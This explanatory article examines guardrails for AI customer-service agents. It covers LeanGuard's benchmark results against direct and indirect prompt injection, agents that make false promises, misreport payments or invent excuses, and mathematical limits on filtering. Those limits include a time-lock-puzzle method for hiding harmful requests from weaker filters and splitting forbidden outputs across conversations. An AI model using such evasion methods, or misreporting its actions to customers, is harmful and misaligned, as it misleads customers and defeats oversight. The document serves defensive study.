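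In 1,390 runs without a guardrail on a benchmark of ordinary customer-service tasks, five Qwen models from Alibaba carried out at least 33 forbidden calls that changed records. With LeanGuard they carried out none, which its design guarantees. When the agents received feedback after a denied call, they completed 70.9% of the tasks, compared with 72.7% without the guardrail, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

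The second benchmark, DTap, adds direct attacks, which are in the user's request, and indirect attacks, which are in material the agent reads. The results are averages over the same five models.

| | Without LeanGuard | With LeanGuard and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Direct attacks that succeeded | 57.9% | 5.9% |
| Indirect attacks that succeeded | 22.3% | 3.8% |
| Legitimate tasks completed | 53.1% | 12.5% |

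Legitimate tasks were lost mostly because the researchers let the agents read records but not change them, which made tasks such as booking a trip impossible. In the medical part, LeanGuard also denied the initial registration of patients, which accounts for 992 of the 1,918 tasks that the agents completed only without LeanGuard.

The same restriction makes the protection look better, because an agent that can't change anything can't make a harmful change. In travel, finance and law, no direct attack succeeded, but the agents also completed no legitimate tasks. In telecom, direct attack success fell from 55.1% to 2.4% and the agents completed as many legitimate tasks as before, though these tasks rarely required changing a record. The ordinary customer-service benchmark did require such changes but contained no attacks, so neither test measures how well LeanGuard stops attacks on an agent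 that is allowed to pay refunds.

Sankar and colleagues then examined the 289 attacks that still succeeded. LeanGuard hadn't allowed a call that changed anything in any of them. In 158 cases it had allowed no call at all, and in the other 131 only calls that read data. The harm was in the reply:

| What the attack was meant to achieve | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| A misstated company policy | 40 |
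| Financial fraud in telecom, for example through a misreported bill | 21 |
| A manipulated diagnosis | 31 |
| An unnecessary request to a traveller for personal or payment details | 58 |
| Other medical harm, such as costly drugs or ignored allergies | 101 |
| Abusive language | 32 |
| Leaked personal data or credentials | 6 |

The attacks in the first three rows, roughly a third of the total, seem to have worked mainly through a false statement. Only the 40 policy misstatements closely resemble the refund agent's false commitments. Some of the requests for travellers' details also relied on a false pretext. A content filter might have caught the abusive language and the leaks, but it would have been unlikely to flag a polite, incorrect account of a refund policy.

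In customer service and travel, DTap judged 430 of the guarded attacks only on the text of the reply, and 130 of them (30.2%) succeeded. Subtracting these from the totals leaves 1,518 other attacks, of which two succeeded. LeanGuard was much more effective against attacks that needed an action, at least while the agents couldn't change records, than against attacks that needed only words.

Without LeanGuard, 41.0% of the text-only attacks succeeded. LeanGuard doesn't check replies, so it is unclear why the rate fell at all when LeanGuard was used. Denied calls may have changed how the conversations went. DTap also left more of the customer-service and travel runs unscored with LeanGuard than without it.

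### What an attack success rate counts

Suppose a customer asks on day 45 for a refund that isn't allowed. The attack may count as a success or a failure depending on whether the judge checks the payment or the reply.

| The agent's reply | Payment | Success judged by actions | Success judged by words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | None | No | No |
| Promises the refund | None | No | Yes |
| Refuses | Sent | Yes | No |
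| Promises the refund | Sent | Yes | Yes |

In *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (2025), Nakash, Kour and colleagues found that manipulative simulated customers could often get agents running on older models to break airline rules, and that reminding the agents of the rules helped only modestly. They judged an attack's success by the agent's actions, so an agent that promised a forbidden refund but never paid it would count as having resisted, even though the company might face a complaint or a claim for damages.

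Judging attacks only by the model's replies can produce the opposite error, counting failed attacks as successes. If a weak model agrees to everything but never manages to call the payment tool, such a judge will record many successful attacks even though no attacker got any money. A guardrail that blocks the model's promises would then appear to prevent theft.

The study of conflicting incentives avoids this problem by recording words and outcomes separately. A judge looks for false claims in the conversation and must support each one with a quotation. The outcome comes from the state of the simulated business, so an agent can't complete an action just by claiming to have done so. Outside debt collection, the success of a lie is

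$$S_i = (1 - C_i)\,W_i,$$

where $C_i$ is 1 if the customer notices the lie and $W_i$ is 1 if the agent withholds what it owes. A test of the refund agent could similarly report one rate for forbidden payments and another for forbidden promises. The shop could then decide how much each matters, which depends partly on whether it would have to compensate a customer who relied on the promise.

### Telling the agent what it can do

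The simplest remedy is to give the agent accurate information about itself. Tang and colleagues compared three remedies: a short factual description of what the agent can do after its reply, stricter instructions on what it may promise, and a guardrail that has the model rewrite faulty replies. The table shows changes in percentage points relative to agents with none of these.

| Remedy | Failures without tools | Failures with a scheduler | Feasible requests refused, with a scheduler |
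|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about the agent | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Instructions about promises | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Checking and rewriting replies | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

The facts turned many empty promises into honest refusals when the agent had no tools. They made almost no difference when it had a scheduler, because knowing about a tool didn't make the agent use it. The stricter instructions made agents refuse to set reminders even when they could. For a refund shop, the facts are still worth including because they take only a few sentences, but they won't stop an agent from reporting a payment that it forgot to request.

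### Checking claims against the record

The rewriting guardrail checks a finished draft. A model extracts each promise, and fixed rules determine whether the agent could keep it and whether the agent made the necessary tool call. A separate prompt asks the model to look for false reports of completed actions. If either check finds a problem, the model that wrote the draft has to rewrite it without the false promise or report.

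The results probably overstate how well this method works, because the same checker selected replies for rewriting and counted the failures afterwards. Any failure it couldn't recognise was neither rewritten nor counted. Compared with human annotators on a sample of 400 labels, it found 92% of the failures, but only 69% of its flags were correct. That sample had an unusually large share of replies with promises, so the precision could differ on ordinary traffic.

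Rewriting also doesn't carry out the missing action. A customer who asked for a reminder is truthfully told that the agent hasn't set one. Corrective feedback before the agent replies, like the feedback some guardrails give on tool calls, might lead it to make the missing tool call, but Tang and colleagues didn't test this.

The checker looks only for the right kind of tool call and doesn't compare the call's details with the agent's reply. A refund agent could pay $6, tell the customer it paid $60, and still pass. To prevent this, the shop would have to compare the amount and order number in the reply with the payment tool's receipt. Ordinary code can make that comparison once a model has extracted the figures.

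Checking the tool log can't catch a promise that breaks policy, because the agent may have described its actions accurately. A guardrail could treat the promise as a proposed action. If the draft reply offers a refund on day 45, the guardrail could check that refund against the same rules that would apply to the payment, and hold the reply if the rules don't allow it. A proof like LeanGuard's would cover the rules but not the step that turns free text into a proposed refund, and a vague promise might not translate into any particular tool call.

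Catching an invented excuse requires comparing what the agent says with the state of the system. *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* suggests having a second model look for contradictions, such as an agent reporting a timeout when the software recorded a successful response. It also suggests checking whether the agent's rules leave it any acceptable answer before it replies, and passing the case to a person if they don't. The paper presents both as untested ideas.

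### Approved wording and records of promises

A shop can also restrict how its agent makes offers. For example, the application could insert a fixed sentence about a refund only after the payment tool has returned a receipt, using the amount and date from the receipt. This prevents the agent from misstating those details, but only if the shop also keeps the model from discussing refunds in its own words. That restriction would make the agent less helpful to a customer with an unusual question.

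Fixed wording may help with refusals too. In the experiment on conflicting rules, the bank's compliance agent had a formal manner and could tell customers that a matter was under review or that it wasn't authorised to comment. It was the only one of five agents that didn't fabricate at the looser of the two restriction levels tested on all five. It did fabricate at the stricter level, so an approved refusal evidently helps only while the other rules let the agent use it. The comparison wasn't designed to test wording, and other differences between the agents may have contributed.

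The shop also needs to keep track of any legitimate promises its agent makes. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) tested agents in group chats where someone other than the person owed a promise might try to cancel it. Keeping a record of whom each promise was owed to reduced the rate of wrongly dropped promises to 0% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 10% for Qwen3.8-27B, but Llama still dropped 49%.

The record also made some agents more likely to carry out promises that the right person had cancelled. Gemma's rate of doing so rose from 53% to 74%, because the record still listed the promise as open. A refund shop that kept such a record would have to update it whenever a customer withdrew a request, or its agent might send a refund for a lamp the customer had decided to keep.

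## Mathematical limits on filtering

Developers can fix many guardrail failures by adding a rule, retraining a classifier or comparing a reply with a database. Several researchers have tried to prove that some failures would remain however well developers did this. Their proofs start from different assumptions, some of which fit a refund shop or a chatbot much better than others.

### An argument from Gödel's theorem

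Vassilev (2025) argues that for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt defeats them. His paper, *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, appeared in the magazine IEEE Security & Privacy in 2026. Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), builds on the logician Kurt Gödel's 1931 proof that any consistent, finite set of rules for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable.

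Vassilev models a guardrail as a checker $C(T,p)$, which returns 1 if the statement $T$ is true and $p$ is a proof of it that the checker can verify. He assumes an ideal AI system that accepts prompts of any length. There are then infinitely many forbidden prompts, since an attacker can always make one longer by adding harmless text. For a forbidden prompt $x$ and a number $n$, let $T$ be the statement that every algorithm that outputs $x$ is longer than $n$ bits. The proof has four steps:

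1. Only finitely many algorithms have $n$ bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. So $T$ is true for infinitely many forbidden prompts.
2. Suppose the checker could verify $T$ for one of them. A program could then go through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until it found a verified one, and output that prompt.
3. This program needs about $\log_2 n$ bits to store $n$, plus a fixed number of bits for everything else. If the fixed part is 10,000 bits and $n$ is 1,000,000, the program has about 10,020 bits.
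4. The program outputs $x$ and is much shorter than $n$, so $T$ is false. This contradicts the assumption that the checker had verified it.

For a large enough $n$, the checker therefore can't verify any statement of this kind, even though infinitely many of them are true.

Vassilev's proof doesn't seem to support the conclusion that some adversarial prompts will get past any policy. The checker can't verify a statement about how short a program that outputs the prompt could be, but a guardrail can block the prompt without knowing that. For example, a guardrail that blocked every prompt would stop every attack without proving anything. The proof also assumes that a program can list the forbidden prompts, because its search program goes through them one by one.

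His informal argument, which doesn't depend on Gödel, is more persuasive. Guardrails have a finite number of rules, while people can express the same intent in countless ambiguous ways. A question about how people break banks' encryption might come from a historian, a student or a thief. This is a good reason to expect attackers to keep finding gaps.

Even if the proof worked, it would establish only that a suitable prompt exists. It would not show how to find the prompt, how much work the search would take or how often attacks succeed. NIST acknowledged in its June 2026 announcement of the article that the proof gives attackers no recipe. The Help Net Security headline *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* fits Vassilev's claim, but it would still be true if the prompt took a thousand years to find.

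### Which policies a filter can enforce exactly

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, assume that a model can produce any finite text. They show that a guard can then block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can always determine in finite time whether a text violates it. A list of banned phrases is decidable, so a filter can enforce it perfectly, and Vassilev's conclusion therefore can't hold for every policy. However, such a list rarely covers everything its owner wants to prevent.

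Policies about what a program does are harder to enforce. Suppose a policy forbids programs that delete a customer's files. A program might search for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and delete the files if it finds one. Mathematicians don't yet know whether such a number exists, so nobody can say whether the program would ever delete the files. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can determine for every program whether it will ever finish. Amer and colleagues use this to prove that no algorithm can determine for every program whether it will perform a harmful action. Under such a policy, every guard makes infinitely many errors, and a guard that blocks everything forbidden also blocks infinitely many permitted texts.

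*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) contains a similar proof for guardrails that decide whether an agent may run a program. It adds that no finite blacklist can cover all dangerous programs.

Real models stop after a maximum number of tokens, so they have finitely many possible outputs. An exact guard therefore exists in principle, if only as an enormous list. Nobody could write that list, because a model with 100,000 possible tokens has $10^{50}$ possible texts of just ten tokens. Vassilev also has a version of his theorem for prompts of limited length, and he points out that nobody has the resources to test them all. That is a good reason to distrust any claim to have tested a guardrail completely, but it doesn't prove that every guardrail has a gap.

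### Harmful results from permitted parts

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, had already connected filtering with undecidable problems. They concede that this result doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory. Another of their arguments doesn't need unlimited memory or unlimited text. A forbidden result $w$ often consists of permitted parts $e_1, \dots, e_n$ and a structure $S$ that combines them:

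$$w = S(e_1, \dots, e_n).$$

A malicious program may consist of functions that are each useful in ordinary software. A user can request them in separate conversations and combine them on their own computer. A filter that examines one conversation at a time finds nothing to block, however accurate it is.

This argument assumes that the model's owner permits every part, that the filter can't connect the conversations, and that the user knows which parts to request and how to combine them. The last assumption excludes many novices. In the extreme case where the parts are single letters, the user would need to know the whole forbidden text to assemble it. An agent can reduce how much the user needs to know by doing the planning itself, as in Ahad and colleagues' experiment with split goals.

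Glukhov and colleagues also describe a worst case in which the filter permits only two replies. A capable model could still reveal a forbidden text one bit at a time, using one reply for 0 and the other for 1. At eight bits per character, a text of 1,000 characters would take 8,000 conversations. The model would have to get every bit right, and the input filter would have to let every request through.

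A guardrail can link a series of actions more easily than a series of answers. A customer might try to get a forbidden $600 refund as ten refunds of $60, each small enough not to need staff approval. The shop's database records each refund, so a rule that adds them up can block the later ones. A chatbot company has no comparable record of the answers a user has combined from several accounts.

Glukhov and colleagues prove that a strict output filter has to block everything or nothing if the model can apply any reversible code to its reply and the filter doesn't know which code the user has chosen. Under those conditions, any output could be a disguised version of a forbidden one. The proof doesn't cover a filter that also reads the prompt, like Anthropic's exchange classifier, because the prompt may reveal the code. Glukhov and colleagues still expect requests split across conversations to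 get past such a filter.

They recommend treating the problem as one of computer security. An owner could allow only inputs and outputs from an approved set, like the refund shop's fixed payment confirmations, or give untrusted users and documents no access to sensitive tools.

### Filters with less computing power than the model

Companies usually choose a filter that is smaller and faster than the model it protects. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that an attacker could exploit this difference under certain conditions. The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which hides a message until someone has done a set amount of computation. To open one common kind, a computer has to find

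$$r^{2^t} \bmod n,$$

the remainder after dividing $r^{2^t}$ by $n$, where $n$ is the product of two secret primes. Without the primes, the computer has to square $r$ a total of $t$ times, and each squaring needs the result of the one before.

With $r = 2$, $t = 10$ and $n = 77$, squaring $r$ ten times and keeping only the remainder modulo $n$ each time gives 16. Someone who knows that $77 = 7 \times 11$ can instead divide $2^{10}$ by $(7-1)(11-1) = 60$, which leaves a remainder of 4, and compute $2^4 = 16$. A real puzzle uses a much larger $n$ and $t$, so it is quick to create with this shortcut but slow to open without it.

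In the proof, the attacker locks a harmful request inside a puzzle and uses the puzzle in place of the random choices that produce an innocent-looking prompt. The model has time to recover and open the puzzle, but the filter doesn't. Ball and colleagues prove that no filter that runs much faster than the model can distinguish these prompts from innocent ones. They assume that:

- time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers believe but haven't proved
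- innocent prompts vary enough to hide a puzzle
- the filter has no access to the model's internals when it checks a prompt
- the model looks for hidden puzzles and obeys what it finds in them.

For the proof, Ball and colleagues constructed a model that satisfies the last assumption, and they concede that its behavior may seem contrived. In the conference version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), Ball, Gluch and colleagues reply that a filter imposed from outside has to work for every model, so one counterexample is enough. This is a fair warning to a regulator that wants a single filter for all models, but it is less relevant to a company protecting its own model. Anthropic's linear probe, for example, falls outside the theorem because it uses the protected model's activations.

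Output filters also have a proven limit, even when they have more computing power than the model. The proof applies only when the harm itself is hard to recognize, as in a complex business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients.

### Layers, repeated attempts and false alarms

An owner can learn more about the risk from a few simple calculations than from these theorems. Suppose two layers each miss 10% of attacks. If their errors are independent, an attack gets past both with a probability of $0.1 \times 0.1 = 1\%$. If the same attacks fool both layers, 10% get through, and the additional layer contributes nothing. For two layers with the same miss rate $m$ and a correlation $\rho$ between their errors, the combined miss rate is

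$$m^2 + \rho\, m(1-m).$$

With $m = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.5$, that is 5.5%, more than five times the rate for independent layers.

Ball and colleagues measured two layers of filtering in a 2026 experiment. They ran 1,097 jailbreak prompts through an input filter, had three models answer the prompts that passed, and ran the same filter on the answers. The models' developers had modified them to answer harmful questions. The last column is the product of the other two, which is valid even if the two layers' errors are correlated, because the output rate covers only prompts that passed the input check.

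| Filter | Passed the input check | Of those, passed the output check | Passed both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | 34.4% | 58.9–67.4% | 20–23% |
| ShieldGemma | 79.5% | 83.5–89.9% | 66–71% |

If Llama Guard's output check also missed 34.4%, independently of the input check, the combined miss rate would be only 12%. The actual rate could be higher because the two checks' errors are correlated. The filter may also be weaker on answers than on prompts, or some answers may have been harmless and the filter was right to pass them.

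Layers that use different information, such as a language model and a refund rule that reads the shop's database, are more likely to make different errors. But an attacker who can work on each layer separately may still defeat them one at a time, as in McKenzie and colleagues' staged attack.

Attackers can also try again. If each attempt has an independent probability $p$ of success, the probability of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

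$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

With $p = 1\%$ and $k = 100$, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. A shop that closes an account after ten blocked attempts would reduce this chance to less than 10% per account, but the attacker may open another account.

Assuming independence can make the estimate too high or too low. If the 1% means that one attack in 100 always works and the others never do, repeating the same attack 100 times still has only a 1% chance of succeeding. An attacker who learns from each block may do better than 63%, because the probability of success rises with each attempt.

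The third calculation concerns honest users. Suppose one request in 10,000 is an attack, and a filter detects 95% of attacks with a false positive rate of 1%. Out of a million requests, 100 are attacks and the filter catches 95 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 legitimate requests, which is 9,999 false alarms, or

$$\frac{9{,}999}{95} \approx 105$$

for every attack it catches. A perfect detection rate would hardly help, since there would still be about 100 false alarms per attack. Lowering the false positive rate to 0.01% would reduce the number to about one.

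A more accurate check of the flagged requests can have a similar effect. If it also detects 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate requests, and its errors are independent of the filter's, about 90 attacks and 100 false alarms remain flagged. But a legitimate request that triggers one model may well trigger another, so the real improvement is probably smaller. Correlated errors therefore reduce the benefit of an additional check for honest users as well as for security.

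### What a defender can still do

A filter can make infinitely many errors across all possible outputs and still almost never make one in ordinary use. Amer and colleagues prove that, for any given pattern of use, some guard blocks everything forbidden and wrongly blocks less than, say, 0.1% of the permitted outputs. This guard allows only a finite list of common, permitted outputs. No general method can produce such lists for an undecidable policy, so the proof doesn't show how to build the guard. The result still means that the impossibility theorem sets no minimum for a filter's average error rate.

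Average accuracy doesn't protect against someone who looks for the errors, however. Let $\alpha$ be the share of uses that come from attackers, $\sigma$ the probability that an attacker gets a forbidden output past the guard, and $\lambda$ the smallest loss from such an output. The expected loss per use is then at least

$$\alpha\,\sigma\,\lambda.$$

If one use in 10,000 is an attack, 5% of attacks succeed, and each success costs the shop $60, the shop loses an average of 0.03 cents per use. If each success costs $10 million instead, the average loss is $50 per use. The same guardrail could therefore be good enough for refunds but far too weak for an application where a single failure could be disastrous.

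Vassilev also recommends making attacks require more resources. His approach combines constant red-teaming, frequent updates, and preparations to limit damage and recover quickly. In NIST's announcement, he describes the goal as a state where "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources". He also notes that attackers who find a weakness in one system usually soon exploit it in others, so even a resource-intensive search can be worthwhile.

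Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor can enforce an exact ban on specified actions if it observes every action and can stop each one before it happens. The monitor can wait until a program tries to do something forbidden, so it doesn't have to predict what the program will do. LeanGuard's checks on tool calls use this principle. It is hard to observe and stop every action when an agent runs commands on a computer, since Toyoda and colleagues found many actions that bypassed the usual controls.

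False statements are harder to stop this way, because delivering the text is itself the harmful action. The monitor would have to judge the text before the customer receives it, which brings back the original filtering problem. Amer and colleagues prove that no guard can separate all true statements of arithmetic from all false ones if the model can produce any such statement. They also note that truth can be decidable for narrower classes of statements, such as those that involve only addition.

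Most of the refund agent's claims are of a narrower kind too, so the theorem doesn't rule out checking them against the shop's records.
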